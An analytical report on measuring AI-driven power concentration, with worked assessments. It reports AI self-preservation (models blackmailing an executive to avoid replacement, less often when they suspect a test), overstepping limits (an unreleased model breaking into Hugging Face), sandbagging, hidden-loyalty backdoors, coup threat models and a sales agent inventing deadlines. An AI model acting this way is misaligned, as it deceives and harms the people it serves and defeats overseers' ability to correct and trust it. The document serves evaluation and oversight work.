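HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

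*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) reports that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia alone therefore adds 83² = 6,889 to the index. The other 17% would add 289 if a single rival held it, and almost nothing if many tiny firms shared it. The index is between about 6,900 and 7,200, far above the threshold, however the rivals divide their share.

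Ownership of the chips is much less concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | 625 |
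| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 25 |
| Total for the five | 14.25 million | 71.25% | 1,239 |

If no other owner has more than Oracle, the remaining 29% can add at most about 140, so the index is between 1,240 and 1,380. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of capacity, but their combined share in the table is 55%.

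Both calculations depend on how the market is defined. Google has the most capacity largely because it designs its own chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than other owners do. But Stead and Hobbs note that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. At the manufacturing stage the index is at least 8,100, and a buyer who switches from one chip designer to another may still depend on the same factories.

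Most of the companies that own computing capacity are not known for their models. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than a quarter of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

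Shares of model use are harder to compare, because one developer may have more users while another handles longer and more valuable tasks, and because OpenAI hasn't published its accounts. An assessor may have to use shares within particular products, such as the 5% at Cursor. These can be more useful for judging a developer's power over a single customer. For example, a hospital that runs everything on one model depends on it completely, even if four developers split the market evenly.

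### What it costs to switch

Concentration indices leave out how hard it is to leave. A customer's loss from a cutoff has three parts:

loss = cost of moving + daily loss × days without a working replacement + lasting loss from a worse replacement

The number of days without a replacement is the time the customer needs to install one minus the notice it gets, or zero if the notice is longer.

Suppose a business would need 120 days to test a new model and rewrite its software. It would spend $150,000 on engineers, lose $10,000 for each day without a working model, and earn $60,000 less a year with the new model. The figures below cover the first year.

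| Notice | Days without a model | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $1,410,000 |
| 76 days, as OpenAI proposed for Cursor | 44 | $650,000 |
| 180 days, the Department of War's limit | 0 | $210,000 |

The notice period matters more here than the quality of the replacement, so a customer can reduce a supplier's power over it by negotiating a longer notice period, even without finding a better alternative. Keeping a second model ready would also shorten the 120 days.

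Customers tend to guess these numbers, but testing would give them better estimates. For a week, a company could send a random 5% of its tasks to its backup instead of its main model, then compare the errors, delays and costs with those of the other 95%.

### Small effects on very many people

Some rough numbers show when Lazar's point about an evenly divided electorate would matter for a developer whose model leans slightly to one side.

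Suppose 10 million people vote in a contest between sides A and B that is expected to be tied, and a widely used chatbot raises every voter's chance of choosing A by half a percentage point. On average, 50,000 votes move from B to A, giving A an expected lead of 100,000.

How much this matters depends on how far the result would vary anyway. If everyone decided independently, chance would typically move the lead by only about 3,200 votes (the square root of 10 million), and A would be practically certain to win. Real voters react to the same news and the same economy, so many of them swing together. If these common swings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300,000 votes, then

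chance that A wins = Φ(100,000 / 300,000) ≈ 63%

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. In Dahl's terms, the chatbot's M is 0.005 for each voter but 0.13 for the result.

| Expected lead without the chatbot | Standard deviation of swings | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 50% | 84% |
| 0 | 300,000 | 50% | 63% |
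| 0 | 600,000 | 50% | 57% |
| −600,000 | 300,000 | 2.3% | 4.8% |

In the last row A starts well behind, and the same 100,000 votes hardly help.

A half-point shift would result if one voter in ten talked to a chatbot like the pro-Carney one in Lin and colleagues' experiment, which gained him 5.0 points, and nobody else was affected. But that chatbot was instructed to persuade, so the estimate may be too high for one that wasn't.

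There is less evidence about the political leanings a chatbot shows when nobody has told it to campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics, and cite earlier work suggesting that these conversations can shift users' views. Lazar cites research with similar findings on writing with an opinionated model. Ordinary use therefore plausibly shifts people's views, but an assessor needs to know by how much. In the example above, reducing the shift from 0.5 to 0.05 points lowers the chance of winning from 63% to 51%.

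An effect this small is also hard for outsiders to detect. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of finding a half-point difference in an evenly split vote. Few academic researchers could pay for that. A developer could do it cheaply by giving random users one of two versions of its model and asking them later about their views, and an independent auditor could check the results. (Users should agree to this first.)

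Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If all the popular models lean the same way, they could have a large combined effect on an election even in a market with a low HHI.

### How AI could concentrate power

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

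No developer comes close to meeting all three conditions today. The chip figures bear on the first, since unequal access to hardware is one way to gain an advantage, but they don't measure the second or third. Cutting off a coding tool doesn't disempower a majority of people, and its users can switch to another. Keeping the conditions separate also helps in choosing a remedy. For example, an antitrust case might address the first condition but do little about a head of state who already controls the army's AI systems.

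Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make it possible for a small group to seize a government. Hadshar explains in *Extreme power concentration* that someone attempting a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to go along, and any of these people can refuse. If AI systems did the work instead, a few people could take over without persuading anyone else.

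The need for cooperation could provide some protection against a plot, because a plan that needs a thousand people is much harder to keep secret than one that needs ten. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 90% with ten participants (0.99¹⁰) and about 0.004% with a thousand. This rough calculation exaggerates the protection, because people's decisions to speak out aren't independent and a plot can survive a leak. Hadshar mentions coups in which a few battalions succeeded by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

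She describes three ways someone might gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup. One is through official channels, where a government might train the systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law. Another is through hacking, which could disable many systems at once or turn them against their owners.

The third is hidden loyalty. A developer's executives, or a foreign agent, might secretly train a model to serve them. It would behave normally in tests and daily use, and serve them only when the opportunity came. If that model then helped build its successors, they might inherit the loyalty. Hadshar thinks outsiders would find this particularly hard to detect if one company's systems were far ahead of everyone else's, because testers would only have weaker models to help them. She suggests auditing the goals models have learned, and improving companies' internal security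 so that no individual can tamper with training.

Another, slower route is through taxes. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens' work produces tax revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, this reason would disappear, even if elections continued.

The coup argument depends on several things that haven't happened, including armed forces trusting AI with enough weapons to overpower everyone else. Hadshar admits that her scenarios may sound far-fetched and that armies will hopefully be cautious, but she worries that a race between countries would lead them to rush. She also acknowledges that a coup would give the plotters control of one government, not of everything. Agents that run shops today still need people to restock the shelves, but that is weak evidence about systems built ten years from now. An army could also become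 dependent on AI well before anyone noticed that its soldiers had lost the ability to refuse.

### What holds a developer back

Competition is the most common check on a developer's power. When OpenAI threatened to leave Cursor, Anthropic was ready to supply more, and a developer that carries out such a threat loses business to its rival. This check works only if rivals have similar abilities. Hadshar thinks that if one company automated AI research first, it might get so far ahead that its customers would have no real alternative, though this lead might not last.

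Open models, which anyone can download, limit a developer's power in a different way. A developer can't take back a copy that a customer is already running, so the customer doesn't need advance notice of a cutoff. But the copy doesn't improve by itself, and the customer has to buy or rent chips to run a large one. Someone who leaves Anthropic for an open model on Amazon's servers no longer depends on Anthropic but still depends on a cloud company. Open models also give would-be plotters a system that no developer can switch off.

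States can force companies to do things, or at least punish them for refusing. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War tested this power. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on the 26th, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation allowed the government to ban its contractors from using Claude as well.

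The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that in August a California court ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority decided that this law doesn't require the supplier to have bad intentions. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the already deployed version of Claude, but the judges treated power as an ability and found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed this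 on 18 November.

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to accept his terms, and Anthropic wanted the Department to accept its limits. Neither got the other to agree, so by Dahl's measure neither had power over the other in this dispute. But the Department could harm Anthropic through thousands of contractors, while Anthropic could only stop selling and go to court.

The company's revenue still more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, although it might have grown even faster without it. The designation may affect other developers more. The former officials warned that no company can keep safeguards in place if any safeguard the Department dislikes could lead to a ban. An assessor could look for this effect by comparing the limits in other developers' government contracts before and after March 2026.

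The dispute is good evidence that a leading developer cannot ignore the state, but it is much less reassuring about the concentration of power in general. A government that can force developers to drop their limits could also end up with AI systems that obey whoever leads it, which is Hadshar's first route to a coup. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. State power protects people against a company with too much power only while courts, legislatures and voters can still restrain the state.

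### A worked assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic is a convenient example because it has published its accounts and both court cases produced evidence about its contracts. The table uses the parts of Dahl's power statement and includes a row for what limits the company. Reach is the number of people affected.

| Part | What is known in early December 2026 | What an assessor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
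| Base | The Claude models, $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and rented computing power | Which abilities no rival can match, and for how long |
| Means | Withdrawing access, contract terms, training Claude to refuse, choosing who gets new models first | Every cutoff in the past two years, with the reason and the notice given |
| Scope | Mostly what customers do at work, such as coding, but also any subject people ask Claude about | Use by type of task, including political and medical questions |
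| Reach | Customers who paid nearly $17 billion in one quarter | The number of users, and the share of customers with no second supplier |
| Amount | No success in getting the Department of War to accept its limits. A large potential loss for any customer that needs longer to replace Claude than its notice period allows. Effect of Claude's ordinary political leanings unknown | Results of switch-off tests, and a randomised comparison of model versions |
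| Checks | Rival developers, cloud suppliers, government buyers, courts, and the trust that elects four of its seven directors | Whether any of these has actually stopped something the company wanted to do |

Suppliers may limit a developer's power more than they appear to. Clubic reports that Anthropic is said to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter, SpaceX received $3.75 billion, more than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing power that quarter. SpaceX also owns a rival developer, so Anthropic could one day end up in Cursor's position.

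On this evidence, Anthropic has considerable power over businesses that have built only on Claude and little over the US government. Its power over what users believe could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Only Anthropic could easily find out, because it controls which version of Claude each user gets.

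## Assessing an AI system's power over people

A powerful developer can build systems that have very little power themselves. For example, a copy of Claude that answers questions about parking permits has hardly any power over the people who ask. An assessor has to find out whether the system itself can influence people or gain resources, whether it tends to try, and whether its deployment gives it the chance.

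### Capability, tendency and opportunity

*Tendency*, which developers and regulators usually call propensity, is how often a system does something when it could. *Opportunity* covers whom the system talks to, which tools and accounts it can use, and how closely anyone supervises it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. It lists the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive under capabilities, "power-seeking" under propensities, and access to tools and the number of users under affordances (roughly, opportunities).

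A simple formula shows why an assessor needs all three:

people influenced per day = conversations × share in which the system tries × effect when it tries

The effect is Dahl's M, the change in the chance that a person does what the system wants. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Effect when it tries | Share of conversations in which it tries | Conversations per day | People influenced per day |
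|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but restrained | 10 points | 0.1% | 100,000 | 10 |
| Weak but pushy | 1 point | 50% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Strong and pushy, in a laboratory | 10 points | 50% | 20 | 1 |

The weak, pushy system would rank last on a capability test, although it influences far more people than the other two. The formula also assumes that a system chooses at random whom it tries to influence. If the restrained system tries only when talking to a minister, the ten people it influences each day may matter more than the pushy system's 500.

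One result can also distort another. A model that refuses to write manipulative messages will do badly on a capability test, and the tester may conclude that it can't write them. A model with no email account will never send a threatening email, but that doesn't show what it would do if it had an account. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had pressured a software maintainer, who refused, so a system can have the opportunity to influence someone and try, but fail.

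The same three questions apply to gaining resources. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The model was able to gain access it hadn't been given, it tried to, and its test environment didn't contain it. The breach isn't evidence that it could have persuaded an employee to hand over a password.

### What current evaluations measure

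Testers first have to decide what counts as manipulation. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) review several definitions. One treats AI persuasion as any process by which a system alters its users' beliefs, which would include a chatbot that corrects a mistake about train times. Another identifies four aspects of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. People disagree about whether language models have intentions, so a tester who requires intent may never find any manipulation. Testers can more easily record what the system did, such as whether it stated something false or invented a deadline, than judge its intent.

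Google DeepMind (2026) published a design that measures efficacy and propensity separately. Like the persuasion experiments described earlier, it assigns participants to groups at random and records their attitudes before and after. One group gets a baseline without AI, and the other two talk to a model, one under "explicit steering" and the other under "non-explicit steering". The researchers also give participants a chance to act.

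Suppose reviewers find manipulative tactics in 8% of the conversations under non-explicit steering and 60% of those under explicit steering. The 60% mostly shows that the model follows instructions, while the 8% is closer to a measure of its own tendency to manipulate. Neither percentage shows that the tactics worked, because the model might have persuaded people with its facts. To test that, researchers would have to forbid the tactics in a random half of the conversations and see whether the model was less persuasive in those.

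Giving participants a chance to act is a valuable part of this design, because attitudes and actions diverged in the petition experiments. But no laboratory study can measure a model's opportunity to influence people, which depends on where a customer later installs it.

Power-seeking tests usually involve no real person. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, language models managed the email of a fictional company and learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't predict how often such behaviour would occur in a real office. The experiment measured the models' tendency to use blackmail under pressure, but it couldn't measure their influence because there was no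 real executive who might give in or report the threat.

Anthropic also ran a version in which Claude first had to consider whether the situation was a test. Claude attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. These models are old by now, but testing is even less reliable for newer ones if they are better at recognising a test.

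### How rules and company frameworks treat influence

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European code requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

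It doesn't define how much distortion is too much. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, be based on capabilities and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The rules for testing are stricter. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Qualified outsiders must also run tests, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.

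The code applies to models, not to the products other companies build with them, so a firm that turns a model into a sales agent has no duties under it. The model's developer must consider how customers are likely to use the model. The firm building the sales agent must still obey the AI Act's ban on certain manipulative practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, but the conditions for a violation are hard to meet.

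In 2026 the discussion moved towards putting the code into practice. At a meeting in March, its signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios (CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*). In July they discussed using real-world data alongside pre-release tests (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*). Adding real-world data is a big improvement for assessing manipulation, because only real use shows how many people a system reaches.

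Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), was published on 17 April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company compares this harm with what would happen without generative AI. It calls the threshold exploratory and gives no numerical cutoff. A company representative told Axios that its tests include human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)).

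Google runs the tests itself and sets an "alert threshold" to warn it before a model reaches the actual threshold. Internal reviewers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may involve outside experts. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That criticism seems right for manipulation in particular, because words like "substantially" leave so much open to interpretation by the people applying them.

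Google's framework treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk. The weak, pushy system in the table above would probably reach none of them, since a one-point effect is hardly substantial for any one person. The framework does consider tendency in another area. It has a new lower level, "stealth and situational awareness", for models that might get around basic oversight, and Google assesses how likely the models that reach it are to behave badly. The 2026 version has no such lower level for manipulation.

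In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the original categories, from its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. These measures restrict a model's tendency and opportunity to persuade people. They may work well, but without a capability threshold, outsiders have no fixed level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must do more.

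OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites concerns about the Hugging Face breach and the hacking skills of its Astra model. The company also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, which takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described closed test environments, alignment tests and monitoring after release. These measures could catch a misbehaving agent, but they wouldn't show how persuasive it is.

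Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying the capability wasn't yet understood well enough. An assessor should check whether the latest version still omits it. In practice, the company studies models' tendencies closely, as in the blackmail experiment, and publishes test results when it releases a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the European code, so they have to assess harmful manipulation even if their own policies don't cover it.

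| | Threshold for manipulation | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | Each developer sets its own tiers | Must match the efforts of likely misusers and guard against sandbagging | The developer, and usually outside evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial change in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm (exploratory) | Early warning tests, some with human participants | Google, with outside experts if it chooses |
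| OpenAI | None since April 2025 | Monitoring and misuse investigations | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | None in the 2024 policy | Tests of tendency before release | Mostly Anthropic |

### From AI power to human disempowerment

These thresholds are partly a response to the fear that AI systems could take control from people altogether. Bales examines a step in that argument that many people skip, from AI systems acquiring a great deal of power to people having less.

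According to Bales, AI systems could gain power without people losing any. In the usual argument, AI systems seek "power to", and only "power over" necessarily leaves another party with less. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more as well. The argument therefore needs further steps to show that people would be disempowered, and Bales works through them for three kinds of disempowerment.

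Domination is illegitimate power over people. An AI system might want it in order to use human labour, or to stop people from switching the system off. Bales notes that domination only makes sense for a system in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weaker system couldn't control people, and a much stronger one would have no use for their work and little to fear from them. The case for domination also depends on whether force works better than trade. People would fight back, probably with AI systems of their own, so paying them might be cheaper and safer.

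Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and friends. A system could cause this by controlling people harshly or by taking the resources they need. The second route doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, because the system can ignore people completely, but it does require a goal that takes enormous resources to pursue. Bales calls a goal broadly scoped if it covers long periods and large scales, such as making as much money as possible forever. A system that only has to judge a stock trade within the next minute doesn't need to take everyone's farmland to do it.

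Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its say in how civilisation develops. This could happen while people live comfortably. In Bales's example, humans keep most of Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything that happens there.

The most radical outcomes would require a very powerful AI system that seeks almost unlimited resources, can seize them, and can defeat or deter everyone who objects. Bales lists ten claims that bear on whether this would happen, including that people will voluntarily hand a lot of power to goal-driven systems. Multiplying the probabilities of these claims would be misleading, because the claims aren't independent and Bales says they needn't all be true. At 70% each, the product would be under 3%. Bales considers the existing arguments speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

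The best reply to Bales is that radical disempowerment may not require any one system to be very powerful or ambitious. A million modest agents could screen job applicants, set prices, draft laws and advise judges, each with a narrow goal and each able to pass any test of power-seeking. Together they could make most of the decisions that matter, and people might no longer be able to understand or change the results. Bales accepts this possibility in his footnotes but sets it aside because modelling it would take a separate paper.

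This reply weakens the claim that radical disempowerment needs extreme AI power. It doesn't show that disempowerment is likely, because people can take decisions back from agents with modest power, at least while they still know how to make those decisions. It also means that assessors won't find the problem by examining one system at a time. They would have to track what share of hiring, pricing or sentencing decisions people still make, and how often people overrule the software.

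Dominating people on a small scale takes much less than taking over the world. An AI debt collection agent that frightens people into paying money they don't owe has illegitimate power over them, or gives that power to its owner, even if it has no larger plan.

### A worked assessment of a sales agent

Suppose a company sells boiler repair plans for $200 a year and uses an AI agent to talk to visitors on its website. The agent talks to 2,000 people a day, has no memory of earlier conversations, and can offer discounts of up to 10%. All the figures in this example are invented.

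The company sends 20,000 visitors at random either to the agent or to an ordinary web page. Of the 10,000 who talk to the agent, 600 buy a plan, compared with 400 of the others. M is therefore 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.006. After 90 days, 450 people in the first group still have their plan, compared with 360 in the second, so the difference has fallen by more than half, from 2 percentage points to 0.9.

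To measure power against resistance, the company takes 4,000 people who have told the agent they aren't interested. The agent ends the conversation with a random half and is allowed to keep trying with the rest. Eventually, 1% of the first group and 2.5% of the second buy.

Reviewers also read 1,000 ordinary conversations. They find no threats, but in 30 of them the agent invented a deadline, such as a discount ending that night. At 2,000 conversations a day, that is about 60 invented deadlines.

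| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Base | The company's name, visitors' attention, permission to offer a discount |
| Means | Advice, discounts, reminders, and an invented deadline in 3% of conversations |
| Scope | One $200 purchase |
| Reach | 2,000 conversations a day |
| Amount | 2 percentage points, or about 40 extra sales a day |
| Persistence | 0.9 points after 90 days, or about 18 of those 40 sales |
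| Resistance | 1.5 points among people who had already said no |
| Control | The company can change the instructions or switch the agent off at once |

The agent has a small but real influence over one kind of purchase, but the power belongs to the company, which collects the money and can stop the agent. The most urgent problem is the invented deadlines. They might explain why so many buyers cancelled, and the company can test this by blocking them in a random half of conversations. They probably wouldn't break the AI Act's ban, since the European Commission's *Recital 29* concerns techniques that distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way, but ordinary consumer law may well forbid them.

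**With a budget.** Now the company lets the agent spend $50,000 a month on advertising without approval. Each $5 brings one new person to the website, so the budget buys 10,000 conversations. If 3% of these people buy a plan and none of them would have done so otherwise, sales come to $60,000. If the company lets the agent spend everything it brings in, the budget grows by 20% a month and reaches about $446,000 after a year. If only 2% buy, sales are $40,000 and the budget shrinks by 20% a month. (This ignores the cost of repairing boilers and assumes that advertising prices don't rise.)

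A difference of one percentage point therefore determines whether the agent's resources grow or disappear. The assessor now has to consider the agent's power to gain resources as well as its influence, and the most important fact about the deployment is who can cancel the agent's payment card. A useful test is to order the agent to stop during a profitable campaign, then check the account to see whether it did.

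An average effect of 2 points could come from a tenth of customers who respond by 11 points, perhaps because they are anxious about a cold house, and the rest who respond by 1. Without memory, an agent can't easily tell the two groups apart, but if it remembers past conversations, it can learn who gives in and return to them. Its effect per conversation could then rise from 2 points towards 11 without any improvement in its arguments.

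The evidence on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive is mixed. *When Personalisation Becomes Manipulation* (Grollier, 2026) cites a study in which an AI debater that knew six facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, had 81% higher odds of increasing agreement, compared with debates between two people. This figure therefore combines the benefit of personal information with the AI's general advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such information added less than half a point. Neither study tested an agent that could return to the same person a week later. The company should switch the memory off for random customers for several months and examine the results for older and poorer customers separately, because an average could hide serious harm to them. Memory changes the assessment from a small influence on many people to possibly strong power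 over a few.

Suppose the agent's developer sells it to hundreds of companies, and it now has a million conversations a day. The reviewers' finding of no threats in 1,000 conversations is then much less reassuring. When testers see no cases in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), which here is 0.3%. That would be up to 6 threats a day at 2,000 daily conversations, but up to 3,000 at a million. To be 95% confident that there are no more than 10 a day, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 conversations and find no threats.

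Much of the power also moves from the boiler company to the developer, which can change what the agent says everywhere with one update. If customers start asking the agent about other topics, such as energy policy, its scope grows too. The assessor should then add the tests for political influence from the previous section.

With all three changes, the agent could pay for its own audience, find the people most likely to give in, and hold more conversations with them than anyone could supervise. Its power would still depend on people unless it could keep its money and access when someone tried to take them away.

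### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

- It reports that 6% of the agent's customers bought a plan and doesn't say how many would have bought one anyway.
- It reports that the system never tried to manipulate anyone, without saying how many conversations the testers read.
- The testers used a different version from the one on sale, or left out its memory, tools or company instructions. A refusal by the test version says little about a version that a customer has told to close the deal.
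- The system could tell that it was being tested. Obvious clues include fictional company names, implausibly convenient secrets and remarks about testing in the model's own reasoning.
- It treats a capability score below a threshold as proof of no influence, without looking at how many people use the system.
- It gives only an average, although the system talks to children, people in debt or people who are ill.
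- The developer moved the threshold after seeing the result. Google's framework allows the company to change an alert threshold when a model is still far from the danger level, which may be reasonable, but the assessor should ask for the old threshold, the new one and the reason.
- Nobody outside the company has read any of the conversations. Under the European code, developers must give regulators at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Five is enough to spot a badly designed test but far too few to estimate how often a system does something rare.
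- The date of the test is earlier than the date on which the system got its budget.
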